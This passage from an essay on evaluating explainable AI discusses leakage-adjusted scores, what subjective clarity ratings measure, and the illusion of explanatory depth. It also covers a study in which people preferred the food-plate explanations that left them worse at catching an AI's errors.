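Suppose 90 of 100 explanations leak and improve predictions by 20 points, while the other 10 make them worse by 10 points. The plain average is a gain of 17 points, but the adjusted score is 5 because it gives the leaking and non-leaking groups equal weight. Subtracting $b_i$ also removes credit for outputs the language model could have guessed from the input.

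The drawback is that a few items can decide the result. If 97% of explanations leak, half of the score depends on the remaining 3%. The language model that detects leaks may also miss hints that a person would notice, or detect hints that a person would miss. Leaks can occur even when explanations and test items are separate, as Poché and colleagues found when explanations revealed the meaning of anonymous class labels.

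### What a clarity rating responds to

The rating questions in these studies differ more than their scales do. Hu and colleagues asked about the clarity of each step, Alipour and colleagues about help with a prediction, Kim and colleagues about understanding of the model's reasoning, and Hase and Bansal about the reasons for an output. Someone could find a display very clear but useless for predicting errors.

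Several qualities, including fluency, can raise such a rating without giving people any information about the model. Fluency may explain some of the extra credit that people gave the failing models in the greyscale experiment.

Familiarity probably matters too. Everyone knows what it means to find a block, so a step labelled "Find" feels clear before anyone has checked the map beside it. *Subjective Understanding is Reduced by Mechanistic Framing* discusses how people judging their understanding of a mechanism may instead answer an easier question, such as whether they know what the thing does or how to use it. A viewer who rates Stack-NMN's steps as clear may mean only that they know what "Find" is supposed to do.

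The effect of length is harder to predict. *The Flatland Fallacy* argues that simple explanations can leave people feeling that they understand something complicated, which would lead them to rate short displays higher. The low ratings for MAC's 12-step displays fit this, but the high ratings for the combined display in Hase and Bansal's tests don't. None of these studies varied length while keeping everything else the same.

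People may also rate an explanation highly because it agrees with their own solution. If they think a photograph shows tennis and the heatmap covers the racket, the model seems to reason as they would. Hase and Bansal told participants to ignore whether the prediction was correct. Ratings were still slightly higher for correct predictions, at 4.44 compared with 4.12 on text and 5.09 compared with 4.64 on tables, but neither difference was significant. In a better test, researchers would ask people for their own answer first, then compare ratings when the model's answer matches theirs and when it doesn't.

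### The illusion of explanatory depth

People also overestimate how well they understand ordinary devices, which Rozenblit and Keil (2002) called the illusion of explanatory depth. *Understanding, fast and shallow* describes their procedure. Participants learned to use a seven-point scale and rated how well they understood the workings of 48 things, such as zippers and can openers. They then wrote a step-by-step causal explanation for four of them. Next, they answered a question that required knowledge of the mechanism, and read an expert's explanation. When they rated their understanding again, the ratings were lower.

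The overestimate was larger for mechanisms than for facts, film plots or procedures such as cooking pasta. One possible reason is that people who know how something behaves assume they also know what goes on inside it. *Misconceptions in Physics Explainer Videos and the Illusion of Understanding* applies this idea to learners watching an explanation, who seem especially prone to overestimating their understanding. According to *Illusions of Understanding in the Sciences*, trusting the source may add to the effect, and so may mistaking a shallow explanation for a deep one.

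A display from a VQA model has several of these features, since it concerns a mechanism, comes from the system itself, and requires the viewer only to watch. In *I Think I Get Your Point, AI!*, Chromik, Eiband and colleagues (2021) tested whether the illusion occurs with AI explanations. Forty people in moderated sessions and 107 online workers used a spreadsheet-like display based on SHAP, which divides a prediction among the input features that contributed to it. People without technical training had to infer the model's general behavior from explanations of single predictions. Their sense of understanding fell when the researchers examined it.

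This is closer to Rozenblit and Keil's procedure than the HIVE result is, where ratings fell only after people saw a disappointing score. But the explanations covered tabular data, so the size of any such effect for heatmaps or named steps is unknown.

Such a drop also doesn't make ratings useless for comparing displays. If everyone overrates their understanding by half a point, the clearer of two displays still gets the higher rating. The comparison fails only if one display inflates ratings more than the other, which seems possible for Stack-NMN, since its labels are easy to recognise and MAC has none. Researchers could test this by having people rate each display, write down what the model would do at each step of a new question, and rate the display again. If the ratings for Stack-NMN fell further than those for MAC, part of Stack-NMN's lead would come from people overrating their understanding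 of it.

### Preferring one explanation and doing better with another

Predicting a model's output is only a stand-in for using the model. *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading in Evaluating Explainable AI* (Buçinca, Lin and colleagues, 2020) compared the two directly. Participants saw 24 photographs of plates of food, and a simulated AI judged whether fat made up more than a certain share of the nutrients. It was right on 75% of the plates. For half of the plates, the explanation showed four similar plates, which the researchers call an inductive explanation. For the other half, it listed the ingredients the AI had recognised, which is a deductive explanation.

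In one experiment, 183 people saw each plate's true fat content and predicted what the AI would decide. In the other, 102 people judged the plates themselves, 65 of them with the help of the AI's recommendation and explanations.

| | Similar plates | List of ingredients |
|---|---|---|
| **Predicting the AI** | | |
| Share of people who preferred it | 62% | 38% |
| Average trust (1–5) | 3.55 | 3.40 |
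| Predictions correct | 64% | 64% |
| **Making the decision** | | |
| Share of people who preferred it | 37% | 63% |
| Average trust (1–5) | 3.44 | 3.68 |
| Decisions correct when the AI was right | 78% | 81% |
| Decisions correct when the AI was wrong | 63% | 48% |

People's preference reversed between the tasks. When they made the decisions, they preferred the explanation that left them worse at catching the AI's errors. Someone relying on their ratings would have chosen the design that was worse for catching errors. Buçinca and colleagues repeated both experiments and report the same main results.

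The researchers attribute this result to mental effort. People have to study an AI's explanations to predict what it will do, so they prefer the kind that is easier to follow, and in the prediction task they rated the ingredient lists as more demanding. When making their own decisions, they can skip the explanation and accept the recommendation, and the researchers suspect that many did so when they saw an ingredient list. The list may also have made the AI look more competent.

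A third study, with only 11 people, supports this account. They made the same kind of decisions while thinking aloud, and eight preferred the similar plates, as people had in the prediction task. Having to talk may have made them pay more attention to the explanations. One participant decided that a slice of cake was probably high in fat, then looked at the similar plates and the AI's recommendation and agreed with both. When people habitually use an explanation to confirm their own answer, they can rate it more highly without making better decisions.

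The evidence against prediction tasks is weaker than the paper's title suggests. Prediction accuracy was the same for both kinds of explanation, and so was overall decision accuracy, within the margin of error. The prediction task did not reveal the difference between explanations on the AI's errors, but that difference rests on three errors per person for each kind of explanation. The two experiments also differed in pay and slightly in the wording of the explanations, which included the recommendation in only one experiment.

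The prediction scores also show why base rates matter. Participants knew the true fat content, so they could have scored 75% by always predicting that the AI would be right, but they scored 64%.

Attention is also a concern in the VQA studies. Alipour and colleagues required people to rate each explanation before predicting, so their results may not apply to someone who glances at a heatmap while trying to get an answer. If anything, the hurried workers in the Vicki study were closer to ordinary use.

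### What ratings are good for

An explanation can help only if people look at it. Buçinca and colleagues accept that trust and preference may predict whether people will pay attention to an AI's explanations, and treat such ratings as a useful addition to performance measures. Suppose a detailed display lets people catch half of a model's errors when they read it, but is so confusing that they read it only 20% of the time. They will catch 10% of the errors. If a clearer display lets them catch only 30% of the errors when they read it, but they read it 80% of the time, they will catch 24%.

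People may also want to understand a decision without wanting to predict the next one. Sieker and colleagues point to European data-protection law, which mentions a right "to obtain an explanation of the decision reached". Someone who has been refused a loan needs an explanation they can follow. The explanation also has to be true, which a rating can't establish.

Ratings can also help researchers interpret a failed prediction test. If people predict badly and rate the display as confusing, a better layout may be enough to improve their predictions. If they rate it as clear, the display may lack the necessary information or be misleading them, and a better layout won't help.

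To predict whether people will inspect an explanation, researchers can use a more direct measure than a rating. They can hide the explanation behind a button during a real task and count how often people open it, especially when the model is wrong.
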